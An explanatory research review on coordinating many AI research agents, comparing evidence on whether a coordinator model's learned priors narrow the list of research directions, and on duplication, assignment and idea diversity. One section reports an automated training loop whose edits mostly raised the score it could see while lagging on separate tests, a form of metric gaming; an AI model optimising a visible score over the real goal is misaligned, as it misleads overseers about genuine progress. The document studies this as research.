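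Results on other tasks were mixed. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. They tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences and suspect that this was the problem. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the best method would work at scale. The directed team's lead may have come partly from finding more tricks that work on two small models and one kind of data.

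### Different starting ideas that soon converged

In an August 2026 follow-up, Chen and colleagues, a group that included two of the same researchers, found no benefit from giving agents different starting points. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train a small model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with one idea shared by all five agents, and seven with a different idea for each agent. The ideas came from a set of seven that experienced safety researchers had written for this task.

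Teams given five different ideas, one shared idea or no human idea had average scores within one another's margins of error throughout, and the teams with no human idea finished highest. Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' methods into eight families and calculated the entropy of each run of eleven consecutive methods. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits and those with a shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the experiment, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of eleven methods when ten belong to one family.

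Twenty-one teams are better evidence than two, but a coordinator could have made the assignments more binding. Each agent had to implement its human idea faithfully first, but could then bring in other ideas, or drop the original if something else clearly worked better. Each agent also began every new attempt by reading a leaderboard of the whole team's methods, so once one family of methods was ahead, all five agents had the same reason to switch to it. Chen and colleagues did not run teams whose agents had to keep to their assigned ideas.

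Anthropic's agents in April were also free to change direction and could read one another's findings, yet they kept working in different directions. This is plausibly because a vague direction leaves room for many ideas, while an agent assigned a single specific method may try its main variations in only a few attempts. If so, a coordinator that assigns specific ideas has to keep supplying new ones. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differ in task, model and team size.

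The jailbreak teams may not have been crowded. If one family of methods is much better than the rest and can still be improved, most agents should work on it. Some of the agents' behaviour fits this explanation, since they switched from training on example answers to training on pairs of better and worse answers once the second approach scored higher. The convergence on sycophancy looks more like the effect of a shared prior. There, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as a well-known 2023 paper had recommended, and Chen and colleagues attribute it to the dominant literature.

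They also report that breadth of exploration doesn't correlate with performance. Their evidence is that entropy stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores rose on all ten of the faults they studied. But the best score so far can't fall as a search goes on, so these results don't show whether a broader team would have improved faster. The jailbreak experiment is much better evidence because it compared teams directly.

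### Assigning a topic and describing the field

Assignment had a larger effect on agents' proposals in *IdeaTaste*, the November 2026 benchmark that compares them with the papers people published that year. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Each agent could search the literature up to the end of 2025 and had twenty steps to write one proposal. In the main comparison, each population was 300 proposals from one model.

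The agents worked under four conditions, which differed in what they knew about their area:

- FREE gave them only a definition of the area.
- TOPIC assigned each agent a research topic but left the choice of problem open.
- LANDSCAPE assigned no topic. It listed the most common tasks, methods and combinations of the two, with the share of 2025 papers on each, so that agents could see how crowded they were.
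- FRONTIER assigned topics as TOPIC did, and also let agents in the second round look up what the first round had proposed.

To measure idea diversity, a language model reduced each proposal to its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. Another model compared these parts with those of the most similar proposals in the same population. Diversity is the share of parts that match none of those proposals, with extra weight on parts that human papers rarely share. If every proposal had a close copy, the score would be near zero.

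The table gives results for automated research, the smallest of the four areas. The idea diversity column is for Qwen3.8-27B. The other columns count the distinct tasks, methods and task–method pairs in proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote as many proposals as there were human papers.

| Condition | Idea diversity | Tasks | Methods | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREE | 18.0% | 36 | 103 | 710 |
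| LANDSCAPE | 22.3% | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| TOPIC | 59.1% | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| FRONTIER | 63.8% | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |
| Human papers | 87.5% | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |

An assigned topic more than tripled Qwen's idea diversity, while the map of the field raised it by four points. For Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, diversity was lower with the map than without it in six of eight comparisons. In machine learning systems, for example, Gemini scored 16.9% when it chose freely, 15.0% with the map, and 53.3% under FRONTIER.

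FRONTIER's advantage over free choice came mostly from the assigned topics. For Qwen and another model, K2 Horizon, adding access to earlier proposals to an assigned topic changed idea diversity by less than five points in every area, and sometimes lowered it. Access to earlier proposals may matter more for coverage, since it raised the number of tasks DeepSeek covered from 125 to 192.

The map probably did so little because every agent saw the same one. Suppose it shows 60% of papers on topic A, 30% on B and 10% on C, and the model tends to avoid crowded topics. Three hundred copies will read the map, reason in much the same way and mostly choose C. If the model tends to choose popular topics, they will mostly choose A. Better information can move the whole population, but the copies will spread out only if something differs between them, such as an assigned topic. The map also described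 what people had published in 2025, so it could not show an agent what the other 299 were about to propose.

A laboratory therefore can't expect to solve duplication by giving all its agents a good survey of the field. It would do better to assign each agent a topic at random, even if the draw ignored which topics were best. IdeaTaste did something close to this, allocating topics according to how often they appeared in the literature, with extra weight on recent years. As in Anthropic's experiment, the candidate list came from people, in this case the researchers who wrote the existing papers.

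### Wider proposals that still missed what people did next

Spreading the agents out brought their proposals only slightly closer to later human work. The standard for comparison is how closely the human papers of 2026 resemble one another. Averaged over all models, areas and conditions, the proposals reached 18% of that level when IdeaTaste compared ideas and 26% when it compared cited literature. No population reached half of it on either measure. For automated research, the weighted share of the parts of human papers that at least one Qwen proposal matched was 1.8% with free choice, 1.9% with the map, 2.7% with an assigned topic and 2.4% under FRONTIER. Human papers matched one another on 10.5%.

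Adding more agents didn't close the gap with humans either. When two of the models wrote 3.8 to 17 times as many proposals, matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. The shortfall was mainly in the approaches and plans within each direction, which agents still choose for themselves when they are assigned a topic.

Low matching could mean that agents proposed good ideas in directions few people have taken. To check, IdeaTaste had eleven reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale for expected success, proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points below the papers they matched, while proposals with no human counterpart scored 26 points below human papers that no proposal had matched. The ratings therefore gave little sign that agents had found good directions people had overlooked.

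The ratings are limited evidence because reviewers were predicting success from a written plan. They also thought the proposal was AI-generated in 86% of their reviews, which may have affected their scores. Still, the finding makes it harder to treat variety as a goal in itself. In the 12-agent example, sending an agent in a new direction helped only if that direction had a reasonable chance of leading to a result.

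### Sharing notes without dividing the work

IdeaTaste did not test agents that could read one another's work but had no assigned topic. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe in detail a software project with this setup. They ran CORAL, an existing framework in which agents choose their own experiments and share their results and notes. Four agents running on GPT-5.5 had to rewrite libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in assembly language. An automatic test scored each version.

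Almost three hours into the run, one agent, which Zhang and colleagues call A, made its version reject undeclared namespace prefixes (short labels that show which vocabulary an XML name belongs to). The score rose from 7.10 to 8.42. A second agent, B, then started working from this version. Both agents decided to add the same feature next, a check for attributes whose names are identical once the prefixes are written out in full. A submitted its version and scored 8.74. Two minutes later B submitted nearly identical code, including a helper function with the same name, and also scored 8.74.

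Both agents noticed the overlap, and A recorded it in the shared notes. Both also thought the next step should be checks on two reserved prefixes. B posted a note to claim this work, but A didn't see it because it had last looked at the list of notes before B posted. A wrote the checks and scored 9.79, and B's version then got the same score. Within 13 minutes, the two agents had each built the same two features.

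CORAL still marked both of B's submissions as improvements because it compared each one with the version B had started from, not with the team's best. A laboratory that counted improvements this way would have recorded four, although only two beat the team's best.

Shared notes were more useful for remembering old results. In another CORAL run, on a compiler for the programming language Lua, an agent found a useful formatting feature, but the team's leading version later came from a line of work that lacked it. More than two hours after the discovery, another agent found the note about it, added the feature to the leading version and raised the best score from 88.46 to 89.01. Two teammates then added the same feature to their own versions, with no benefit to the team.

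Notes also depend on agents looking at them at the right time. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied this with short arithmetic problems in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Four agents shared a store for intermediate results, but none knew that the others used it. Two of the agents each needed a number that only the other could work out. With GPT-6 Astra, agents read one another's entries in all 50 trials when their instructions reminded them to check the store again before submitting, and in one trial of 50 without the reminder. Another researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got the same two numbers. Across the models tested, agents read a visible entry in 493 of 501 trials, but without the reminder, Astra's agents looked only once, at the start, when the store was empty.

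Sharing a number is much simpler than dividing up research, but bad timing caused trouble on libexpat too. If A had checked the notes just before it started on the reserved prefixes, it might have seen B's claim. The first overlap would have been harder to prevent this way, because B had looked at the shared log before A submitted anything. Checking again before submitting would have shown B that the feature already existed, but by then B would have written its own version. A system could instead require agents to reserve a task before starting and reject a second reservation for the same task. Such a system would be a simple coordinator, because the software would control who works on what.

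### What happened when the assignments were withheld

Zhang and colleagues built a system in which a model called the Advisor reads a summary of all the results so far and assigns an experiment to each of three Workers. The Workers can't see one another's work. To measure the effect of the assignments, the researchers saved the state of a run at two points and continued the run from each point three times with assignments and three times without.

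In one libexpat continuation without assignments, the Advisor still wrote proposals, but the software did not pass them to the Workers. The Advisor had proposed that one Worker handle namespaces, another decode the sequences that stand for special characters in text, and the third handle XML declarations. Instead, all three Workers chose to write the special-character decoder, and none of them improved the score. The Workers in the other two continuations also overlapped in this way.

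Without assignments, the Workers made 84% less progress on libexpat from the earlier starting point and 53% less from the later one. From the earlier point, the average score rose from 16.12 to 18.78 with assignments and to 16.54 without. On a second task, making a small program run in fewer processor cycles, progress was 11% and 46% lower without assignments. These figures are less convincing because the 11% is a difference of 2.7 cycles, about as much as repeated runs varied, and the 46% is also within the variation between runs. Assignments probably help more on libexpat because it has many separate features, so three Workers can each add something without interfering with one another.

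The Workers without assignments couldn't read one another's notes either, so this comparison doesn't show how much assignments help agents that can already share notes. Another variation kept the assignments but let Workers read the whole record and one another's code. Average progress fell on both tasks, which suggests that the extra material distracted them. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite with agents that had no coordinator. A team working on sycophancy achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with a shared forum and 17.1% without it, though they ran each version only once. Both results make sense if agents need some way to learn from their teammates, and an Advisor can provide it by passing on only what a Worker needs.

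The Advisor and the Workers ran on the same model. Three Workers choosing separately all picked special characters, but the Advisor, which had to fill three places at once, came up with three different features. A coordinator can therefore prevent this sort of duplication even if it shares its agents' learned prior. However, the Advisor had an easier job than a research director would, because every feature it could usefully assign already existed in the original libexpat.

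## The reply that the coordinator's own priors narrow the list

A laboratory doing new research has no finished version to copy from, unlike the Advisor with libexpat, so a person or a model has to write the candidate list. With thousands of agents to keep busy, it will probably be a model, and quite possibly the same one the agents run on.

The reply to the argument for a single coordinator starts from this fact and has four steps:

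1. The coordinator writes the candidate list from its learned prior, so a direction that its training makes unlikely may never get onto the list.
2. It ranks the list by the same prior, so a good direction can be on the list and still get no agents.
3. A direction that nobody tries produces no results, so nothing corrects the coordinator's low opinion of it.
4. Agents inside a direction share a prior about how to pursue it, so their work can be narrow even when the list is broad.

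These steps can fail independently. A coordinator might write a broad list but rank it badly, or sensibly rank a list that has large gaps.

### What a wrong rating costs

In the 12-agent example, the coordinator put the probabilities that A, B, C and D hold a result at 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.02, and sent no agents to D. Suppose it was right about A, B and C, but D's true probability is 0.4, as high as B's.

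| | A | B | C | D | Expected results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's plan | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Best plan | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.41 |

The best plan moves one agent from each of A, B and C to D. This lowers the expected number of results from A, B and C by 0.07 in total and adds 0.35 from D. By leaving D out, the coordinator loses a fifth of the results it could have expected from its agents.

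The coordinator's records would not show the loss. It predicted 1.13 results and, because it was right about A, B and C, it gets 1.13 on average. If it made the same mistake on a hundred similar problems, it would predict 113 results and find about 113, divided among A, B and C much as it expected. Anyone who compared its forecasts with the outcomes would think it an excellent judge of research, because the comparison would cover only the directions that received agents, and D received none.

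### How Claude filled a list

The most direct evidence on how a model writes a candidate list comes from Anthropic's weak-to-strong project. In the main experiment, people supplied the nine vague directions. During development, however, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions, such as self-training. Agents without assigned directions later gathered there too. Further rounds of sampling, verification and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

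Claude wrote this pool before any agent had a score to improve or a teammate's notes to copy. Imitation of early successes is therefore unlikely to explain the skew, though it could explain some of the crowding in the team without directions. The skew seems to come from the learned prior, which affected the planning as well as the experiments.

The evidence is thin, though. Wen and colleagues say these findings are preliminary and not validated at full scale, although the patterns were consistent across many development runs. They give no figure for the skew. Agents working from the pool also did much worse, but that doesn't measure the harm from a narrow list, because Claude's pool also differed from the human list in containing specific ideas instead of vague directions. Many of these ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted computing power that they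 would otherwise have redirected after the first bad signs. A pool of specific ideas written by people might have had the same trouble. Chen and colleagues' jailbreak teams that started from experienced researchers' specific ideas did no better than teams that started from none. The fairest test would be to ask Claude for nine vague directions and compare them with the human nine, but Wen and colleagues don't report such a test.

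It makes sense that more sampling would help without solving the problem. In the earlier example with twenty directions, the model proposed each of the fifteen least likely ones about once in 150 attempts, so a thousand attempts would very probably include all fifteen. About half of the attempts would still produce the same direction, but the coordinator can delete repeats. However, a direction that the model proposes once in a million attempts would have only about one chance in a thousand of appearing in those thousand attempts. Verification and debate can't do much to recover missing directions, because they work on ideas that the model has already proposed.

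Evidence from a more open-ended setting suggests that a model's list will resemble an expert's first ideas. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two papers and asked an author of each paper to assess the results. Both authors noted that the agents' candidate hypotheses were similar to their own initial approaches. An expert's first ideas are usually sensible, but the agents did not substantively answer either question. If the answer lies beyond those first ideas, a list limited to them will not include it, however many agents the coordinator has.

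### Whether the ranking is worth following

A coordinator's ranking could be poor even if its list were complete. One could test this by having a model write a list, then comparing choices made from it with and without the model's judgement. An experiment by He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, comes close to this test.

They studied a loop in which a model proposes a change to training code, software runs the new code, and the change stays if the score improves. The main model was Claude Opus 4.7, and the four tasks included training a small language model from scratch and teaching another to solve math problems. For comparison, they ran a version that picked changes at random from a fixed collection the same model had written in the first round. The model's prior still determined the collection's contents, but no model chose what to try next.

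After 300 rounds, the random version had improved the loop's own score about half as much as the ordinary loop had. He and colleagues also measured progress on separate tests of the ability each task was meant to improve. The ordinary loop's gain on those tests was 38% to 49% as large as its gain on its own score, compared with 74% to 81% for the random version. These averages imply that the random version achieved between 81% and 98% of the ordinary loop's improvement on the separate tests, so the model's choices, compared with random ones, had mostly improved the score the model could see.

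This is evidence against relying on a coordinator's own sense of what is promising, but it has limits. The experiment had three to five runs per task, all on small models, and the results varied from run to run. The ordinary loop also reacted to its score as it went, so a misleading score accounts for some of the poor choices. A coordinator that ranks broad directions before work begins also has a different task from a model choosing its next edit.

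Other evidence suggests that ranking does not always narrow the range of ideas. In the study by Tang and Yang, ideas from Co-Scientist, the framework that ranks ideas in a tournament, had a breadth of 0.563, slightly above the 0.546 for a single prompt with no ranking. Co-Scientist covered fewer of the next year's common keywords, 28.2% against 33.1%, so the tournament may have favoured ideas further from the field's direction. Co-Scientist also rewrites hypotheses between rounds and rewards novelty, which could hide any narrowing caused by the ranking.

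People also rank research directions badly. Wen and colleagues found that agents succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail. They wonder whether research on problems like theirs needs taste at all, or just diversity. They point out that estimating the probability that each training label is correct sounds elegant but may do worse than training a model on its own predictions. If human rankings are also unreliable on such problems, replacing the model's ranking with a person's would not remove the second step of the reply.

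### Why results may not correct the prior

A coordinator whose priors favour a few directions could still learn from experience. When those directions stop yielding improvements, it should try others. The loops in He and colleagues' paper are a good place to look for this shift because they received a score after every experiment.

Over 500 rounds, the loops' code edits looked as varied as ever, but the number of distinct kinds of idea among them fell by 50% to 70%. When the task was training a model to follow instructions, the idea entropy of the last twenty accepted changes, sorted into nine categories, fell from about 2.5 bits at round 30 to 1.7 bits at round 300. The same narrowing occurred with GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, and it got worse in one run that continued for 1,000 rounds.

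He and colleagues attribute this to the model's prior, which strongly favours changes to the learning rate and the optimiser (the procedure that updates a model's weights), and to the rule for accepting changes, which amplifies the preference. Suppose that 60% of a model's proposals adjust the learning rate and that all kinds of change are equally likely to succeed. About 60% of the successes will then be learning-rate adjustments, so the history given to the model will contain many successes for the learning rate and few for each other kind of change, even though the success rates are the same. If the model responds by proposing more of what has succeeded most often, the next stretch of history will be more lopsided.

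Better information about the changes already tried did little to broaden the search. In one version, the software ran a separate test every ten rounds and undid recent work if the loop's own score had risen too far above the score on that test. Gains became more genuine, but the number of kinds of idea still fell by 55% between rounds 60 and 300, compared with 68% in the ordinary loop. The model could learn from the separate test that a learning-rate change had failed, but not what else might work.

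Narrowing can reverse, however. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analysed 10,000 experiments and found that the variety of configurations rose and fell in cycles. Entropy reached 2.8 after about 400 ideas, fell to 0.8 after about 800 as the search settled on one pretrained video model, and rose to 3.8 by about 1,800. The paper attributes the recovery to diversity budgets, which forced the search to explore again, though a second agent with different habits had also joined by then and may have contributed. Either way, the recovery came from a change in how the search was organised, not from the scores alone. The two agents later converged again because both could see the same leaderboard.

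Even when the coordinator tries a neglected direction, one attempt may mislead it. In the 12-agent example, if D's true probability is 0.4, an agent sent to D has a 20% chance of finding a result. The other 80% of the time it finds nothing, and a coordinator that follows Bayes' rule then lowers its rating of D from 0.02 to about 0.01.

A good research agent may do better than this arithmetic implies, because it can see why an attempt failed. Wen and colleagues give the example of a training run that collapses because its gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights, become too large. A search based only on scores might drop the entire direction, but an agent that reads the training logs could fix the settings, run the training again and perhaps get a strong result. This weakens the third step of the reply, but only for directions that get at least one capable agent, because the others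 produce no logs to read.

### Underrated directions and missing ones

A large population affects directions that the coordinator rates too low very differently from directions that it never thinks of, but people who make this reply often treat the two as the same problem.

The rule sends each new agent where it seems to add most. If the coordinator rates D at 0.02, the 15th agent is the first to work on D. If the rating is a hundred times lower, at 0.0002, the 34th agent is the first. Each halving of the rating delays D by only about three agents, one for each of the other directions, because agents on A, B and C use up those directions quickly. A laboratory with fifty agents would therefore try D even if the coordinator thought it almost hopeless. But if D isn't on the list, it gets no agents, however many there are.

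Getting a direction onto the list is also harder than reaching it once it is listed. In this example, if a model rates a listed direction a hundred times lower, the laboratory needs 19 more agents to reach it, but if the model is a hundred times less likely to propose the direction, the coordinator needs a hundred times as many attempts to list it. A strong prior against proposing a direction is therefore a much more serious problem than a strong prior against its success, although a long list is still feasible because an attempt at listing ideas takes far less compute than a research agent.

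The reassuring numbers for underrated directions depend on several assumptions. One is that returns fall quickly. If each agent on a live direction had a 10% chance of finding the result instead of 50%, agents would keep being useful on A, B and C for much longer. Another is that the list is short. The table shows when D would get its first agent under different assumptions:

| Laboratory | D rated at 0.02 | D rated at 0.0002 |
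|---|---|---|
| A, B and C on the list; agents succeed 50% of the time | 15th agent | 34th agent |
| A, B and C on the list; agents succeed 10% of the time | 85th agent | 216th agent |
| 300 directions like C on the list; agents succeed 50% of the time | 1,201st agent | 3,001st agent |

The rule also assumes that the laboratory keeps adding agents no matter how little they seem to contribute. A laboratory that required each agent to add at least 0.025 expected results would never send one to D, because at a rating of 0.02 the first agent there appears to add only 0.01. For that laboratory, underrating D has the same effect as leaving it off the list. The same is true if D, like direction E earlier, needs a critical mass of agents.

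Which problem matters more therefore depends on how many agents the laboratory has for each direction. A laboratory with many good directions and few agents will suffer mainly from bad rankings. Automation is likely to give laboratories more agents than good directions, in which case they will pursue most of the directions on the list and be limited by the ones missing from it.

### Choices that the list doesn't cover

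Even with a complete list, each agent still has to decide how to pursue its direction. *ResearchGym* found that once agents had one approach that ran, they tended to keep patching it instead of trying alternatives. One result was the four continual-learning methods that had different names but the same recipe. In another task, matching pictures with captions, every method was designed to make the model's matches more confident. The agents often took their approach from the task's baseline code, so both that code and the prior narrowed their work.

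In one materials science task, agents had to improve how a language model splits technical text into pieces. All three of their approaches used rules to keep chemical terms in one piece. The original published solution involved collecting thousands of documents, building a new dataset and training a model on it. A coordinator could have listed "improve how the model splits chemical terms" and assigned an agent to it, and the list would have looked complete even though it didn't mention collecting data or training a model.

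Asking agents to spend longer choosing an approach may not be enough. In trial runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents often explored too little before committing to an approach, so the researchers set a minimum time for early exploration. After the final runs, the researchers still concluded that agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

*IdeaTaste* gives examples of how proposals and human papers on the same problem differ. Some language models consist of many component networks, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. Fetching experts from slower memory takes time. One human paper retrained the part of the model that picks experts so that it would favor recently used ones. A proposal from Qwen3.8-27B left the model unchanged and added software to predict which experts it would need and fetch them early. In a different proposal,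 however, one of Qwen3.8-27B's agents happened to choose retraining the part that picks experts, so Qwen3.8-27B was capable of suggesting that approach.

Such mismatches arise partly because there are more ways to solve a problem than to state it. Human papers on automated research also match one another much less often on approach (4.5%) than on problem (19.1%). But the models' match rate on approach was even lower than 4.5%.

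The strongest evidence against the fourth step of the reply is that copies of one model do not always settle on the same approach. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) examined eight runs of the same model on one task, all from the same starting state. The runs got stuck for long stretches at very different scores. When the researchers mapped the solutions by how similarly they functioned, each run mostly stayed in one small region, which they call an idea basin. If the shared prior had determined everything, all eight runs should have reached similar scores. Small accidents early in a run apparently determine where it ends up, so a laboratory can get some variety within a direction just by starting several agents on it. This variety is still limited to the regions that one model tends to reach, and a run that lands in a poor region may stay there.

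A lack of ideas may also not be what limits agents. ResearchGym gave some agents a short description of the published solution's main idea. On continual learning, the agent with this hint reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the best run without one and 86.8% for the strongest method supplied with the task. On a reinforcement learning problem, the agent understood the hint and planned to build a model that would generate extra training data, but the model never produced any. ResearchGym concluded that agents were limited more by their ability to carry out ideas than by their ability to come up with them. If so, a laboratory would gain little by adding missing directions to the list.

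That conclusion is probably out of date. The agents ran on GPT-5, a model from 2025, and even then the hint seems to have helped on the materials task, where the agent reached 83% of the published score with it and at most 49% without it. In the open-ended case studies of 2026, agents could use hundreds of hours of computing time on real experiments without trouble, but they still failed to answer the questions. As agents get better at running experiments, the choice of what to run matters more.

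### Whether the missing ideas were any good

A defender of the coordinator can accept much of this and still deny that it is a problem. Good researchers ignore most possible ideas because most are bad. A model trained on a large part of the scientific literature has learned what tends to fail, and its list may be short because it leaves out ideas that are likely to fail. If D's true probability is 0.02, the coordinator was right to send no agents there.

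Narrow work sometimes succeeds. In ResearchGym's task on explaining predictions from time series, four of the five methods were variants of one standard technique. This was also the only task on which any of the main agent's runs beat the published solution, scoring 0.589 against 0.463 on one of the two main measures. He and colleagues allow that narrowing would be harmless if it meant the loop had found the most useful changes, but they doubt that it did, because the gap between the loop's score and the separate test results widened as the ideas narrowed.

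IdeaTaste's blind review tests the defence more broadly and gives it some support, because reviewers expected the least success from proposals that no human paper matched.

However, the defence is about ideas that the models leave out, and for these the better evidence is the human papers that no proposal matched. If the models' priors were filtering out bad ideas, those papers should look worse than the ones that proposals did match. The reviewers saw almost no difference:

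| Reviewers' score out of 100 | Human papers that a proposal matched | Human papers that no proposal matched |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 72.4 |
| Overall rating | 50.0 | 49.0 |

The models therefore missed work that reviewers considered about as good as the work the models anticipated. This counts against the idea that the models mostly leave work out because they judge it soundly.

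The comparison can show that some of the omitted ideas are good, but not how common good ideas are among them. People choose which projects to pursue and which to release, often after they know whether the project worked, so these papers were selected from a much larger number of ideas. Reviewers may also have rated them highly for expected success because the abstracts described finished work. Each column of the table covers only 48 papers with two reviews each, and some of the matched papers resembled the proposal only in the problem they addressed.

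How much a laboratory loses depends on how many of the omitted directions are as good as B. If one in a thousand is, a coordinator loses little by ignoring them all, because finding that one would take more agents than it is worth, but if one in ten is, the coordinator loses a great deal. Ratings of written plans can't settle which is the case. Someone would have to have agents carry out a sample of the ideas that a coordinator left out.

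## Whether a coordinator can find directions its priors leave out

To find ideas its coordinator left out, a laboratory could try prompting the same model differently or bringing in ideas from other sources. Methods for both exist, though most were designed for other problems. Some mainly keep agents from repeating one another, which doesn't help when the coordinator has rated a good direction low or left it off its list.

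### Showing the model its earlier ideas

A model that starts a fresh session has no record of what it proposed in earlier ones, so it will often give its most probable answer again. The simplest remedy is to put the earlier proposals in the prompt and ask for something different.

In the example with twenty directions, fresh sessions would need about 500 attempts on average to produce all twenty, because the model so rarely proposes the least likely ones. If the model never repeated a direction already on the record but otherwise kept its usual preferences, it would produce all twenty in twenty attempts.

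Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tested several ways of getting varied ideas from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The task was to invent products for college students that would sell for less than $50. For each method, they calculated the average embedding distance between 100 ideas, and they did the same for ideas from students on a product design course.

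| How the ideas were produced | Average distance |
|---|---|
| One idea per session | 0.452 |
| Existing ideas, each made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| A hundred ideas at a time | 0.679 |
| With a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| Short drafts first, then revision for variety | 0.698 |
| With a random design constraint | 0.735 |
| A student's problem with a new solution | 0.739 |
| With a random persona | 0.757 |
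| Students' own ideas | 0.773 |

Separate sessions, which a laboratory uses when it asks each of its agents separately for a promising direction, gave by far the least variety of the methods in the table. When the model writes a hundred ideas at a time, it has a record of its earlier ideas, which probably explains most of the difference.

Personas and constraints raised variety further by changing the starting point. One persona was a nursing student who works night shifts, and one constraint was that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope. The sonnets changed the prompt just as much but hardly helped, so the variation apparently has to be relevant to the task. Asking for bolder ideas backfired, because many of the revised products ended up with the same sort of feature, often a scent. A model also has learned expectations about what a bold idea looks like, so a coordinator that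 asked for a more radical version of every direction might repeatedly get the same kind of radical idea.

More eccentric personas, including Martians, moved the model's ideas further from the students', but the ideas still clustered, now in areas that few students had explored. The distance from each student's idea to the model's nearest idea is a better measure of what the model leaves out than this kind of variety. As the model's pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell slightly, from 0.546 to 0.478, and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell less, from 0.762 to 0.711.

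Terwiesch and colleagues found that the further a student's idea was from the model's nearest one, the less willing customers were to buy it, so the ideas the model missed were not especially good. The defence that a narrow list leaves out weak ideas fits this result better than it fits IdeaTaste's reviews of research papers. But shoppers can judge a cheap product from a short description much more easily than anyone can judge a research direction from a proposal.

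*IDEAgent* (2026) uses a record of earlier ideas to generate new research proposals. One model reads five to eight background papers and writes a proposal. A second model summarizes its problem, mechanism, novelty, assumptions and expected effect. Other models then score the proposal and compare it with earlier ones. The next prompt includes the summaries of earlier ideas and patterns drawn from the rejected ones, with an instruction to propose a different problem or mechanism. The system tries once to repair a proposal that narrowly misses the required quality, and it can also refine accepted proposals. A revised version counts as the same idea, so the system can't raise its total by rewording.

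The test covered 32 topics in computer science, with ten ideas on each. The main measure, called Yield, discards any idea that scores too low on non-obviousness, soundness or clarity, then counts the ideas in the largest group whose members all differ sufficiently from one another. At the stricter of two thresholds for non-obviousness, IDEAgent produced at least one qualifying idea on 27 topics, and the best competing system did so on eight.

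Most of that lead came from better ideas rather than more varied ones. A simpler system that kept a record but never repaired or refined anything had an average Yield of 1.9 at lenient thresholds, compared with 3.6 for IDEAgent. A third system, which wrote thirty ideas and kept ten, with an emphasis on distinctness, produced the most varied ideas. All the judges were language models, and Yield counts only the ideas a system produced, so the results don't show whether there were good directions that every system missed.

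A record could also help with omission if the model ran out of other ideas. With all twenty directions in the example on the record, the model would then have to propose even a direction that it normally proposes once in a million attempts. But it can always propose a variant of an earlier idea or a combination of two. IDEAgent rejects combinations that are too close to what it already has, but a judge strict enough to make the model propose the rare direction will also let through a lot of nonsense that only looks new.

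### Rejecting what the field already expects

Proposals can also be checked against the published literature. Chen and colleagues reran their experiments on sycophancy and power seeking with one extra rule. Before an agent could train anything, another model searched the web and rated how surprising the proposed method would be to a researcher who knew the field. Only methods that scored above 60 out of 100 went ahead, but agents could resubmit as often as they liked.

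The surprise rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The model could therefore propose methods well outside its usual range once it was kept from using the familiar ones. Some directions that seem to be missing from its priors are only passed over because it strongly prefers others, and persistently refusing its preferred methods can overcome this.

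The effect on results is less clear. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score with the rule, and 23% without it. On power seeking, both figures were 41%. In a separate test, another model tried to provoke bad behaviour from the trained model in open-ended conversations. The surprising method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The 11-point improvement on sycophancy may also be chance. When Chen and colleagues repeated runs on that task for a different comparison, scores varied by more than the differences they were measuring, the largest of which was about 12 points.

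### Keeping the best idea of each kind

Suppose a new way of adjusting the training data scores 0.7, and the first attempt at changing the architecture scores 0.2. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring ideas will drop the architecture change, although it may have been a poor attempt at a good direction. Quality-diversity search methods avoid this by keeping the best idea of each kind.

In the standard version, someone chooses the features that define a kind, for example which part of training an idea changes and how much computing power it needs. Each combination of features is a cell in a grid. The program picks an idea from the grid, alters it, tests the result and works out which cell the new idea belongs in. If that cell is empty or its current idea scores lower, the new one goes in. The architecture change, with its score of 0.2, stays in the grid until a better architecture change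 replaces it, and the program can keep building on it.

A grid archive addresses the lopsided histories that narrowed the search in He and colleagues' experiments, because it would show the model only the best learning-rate change alongside the best change of each other kind. This keeps a direction from being dropped after a weak start, but only if someone has already tried it.

A grid also shows some omissions, because an empty cell marks a combination that nobody has tried. But a person or model with its own priors chooses the grid's features. If the grid has rows for data, architecture and loss function, it has no empty cell for an idea that changes none of them. *IDEAgent* does not use a grid because research ideas often combine several interventions and fit badly into fixed categories.

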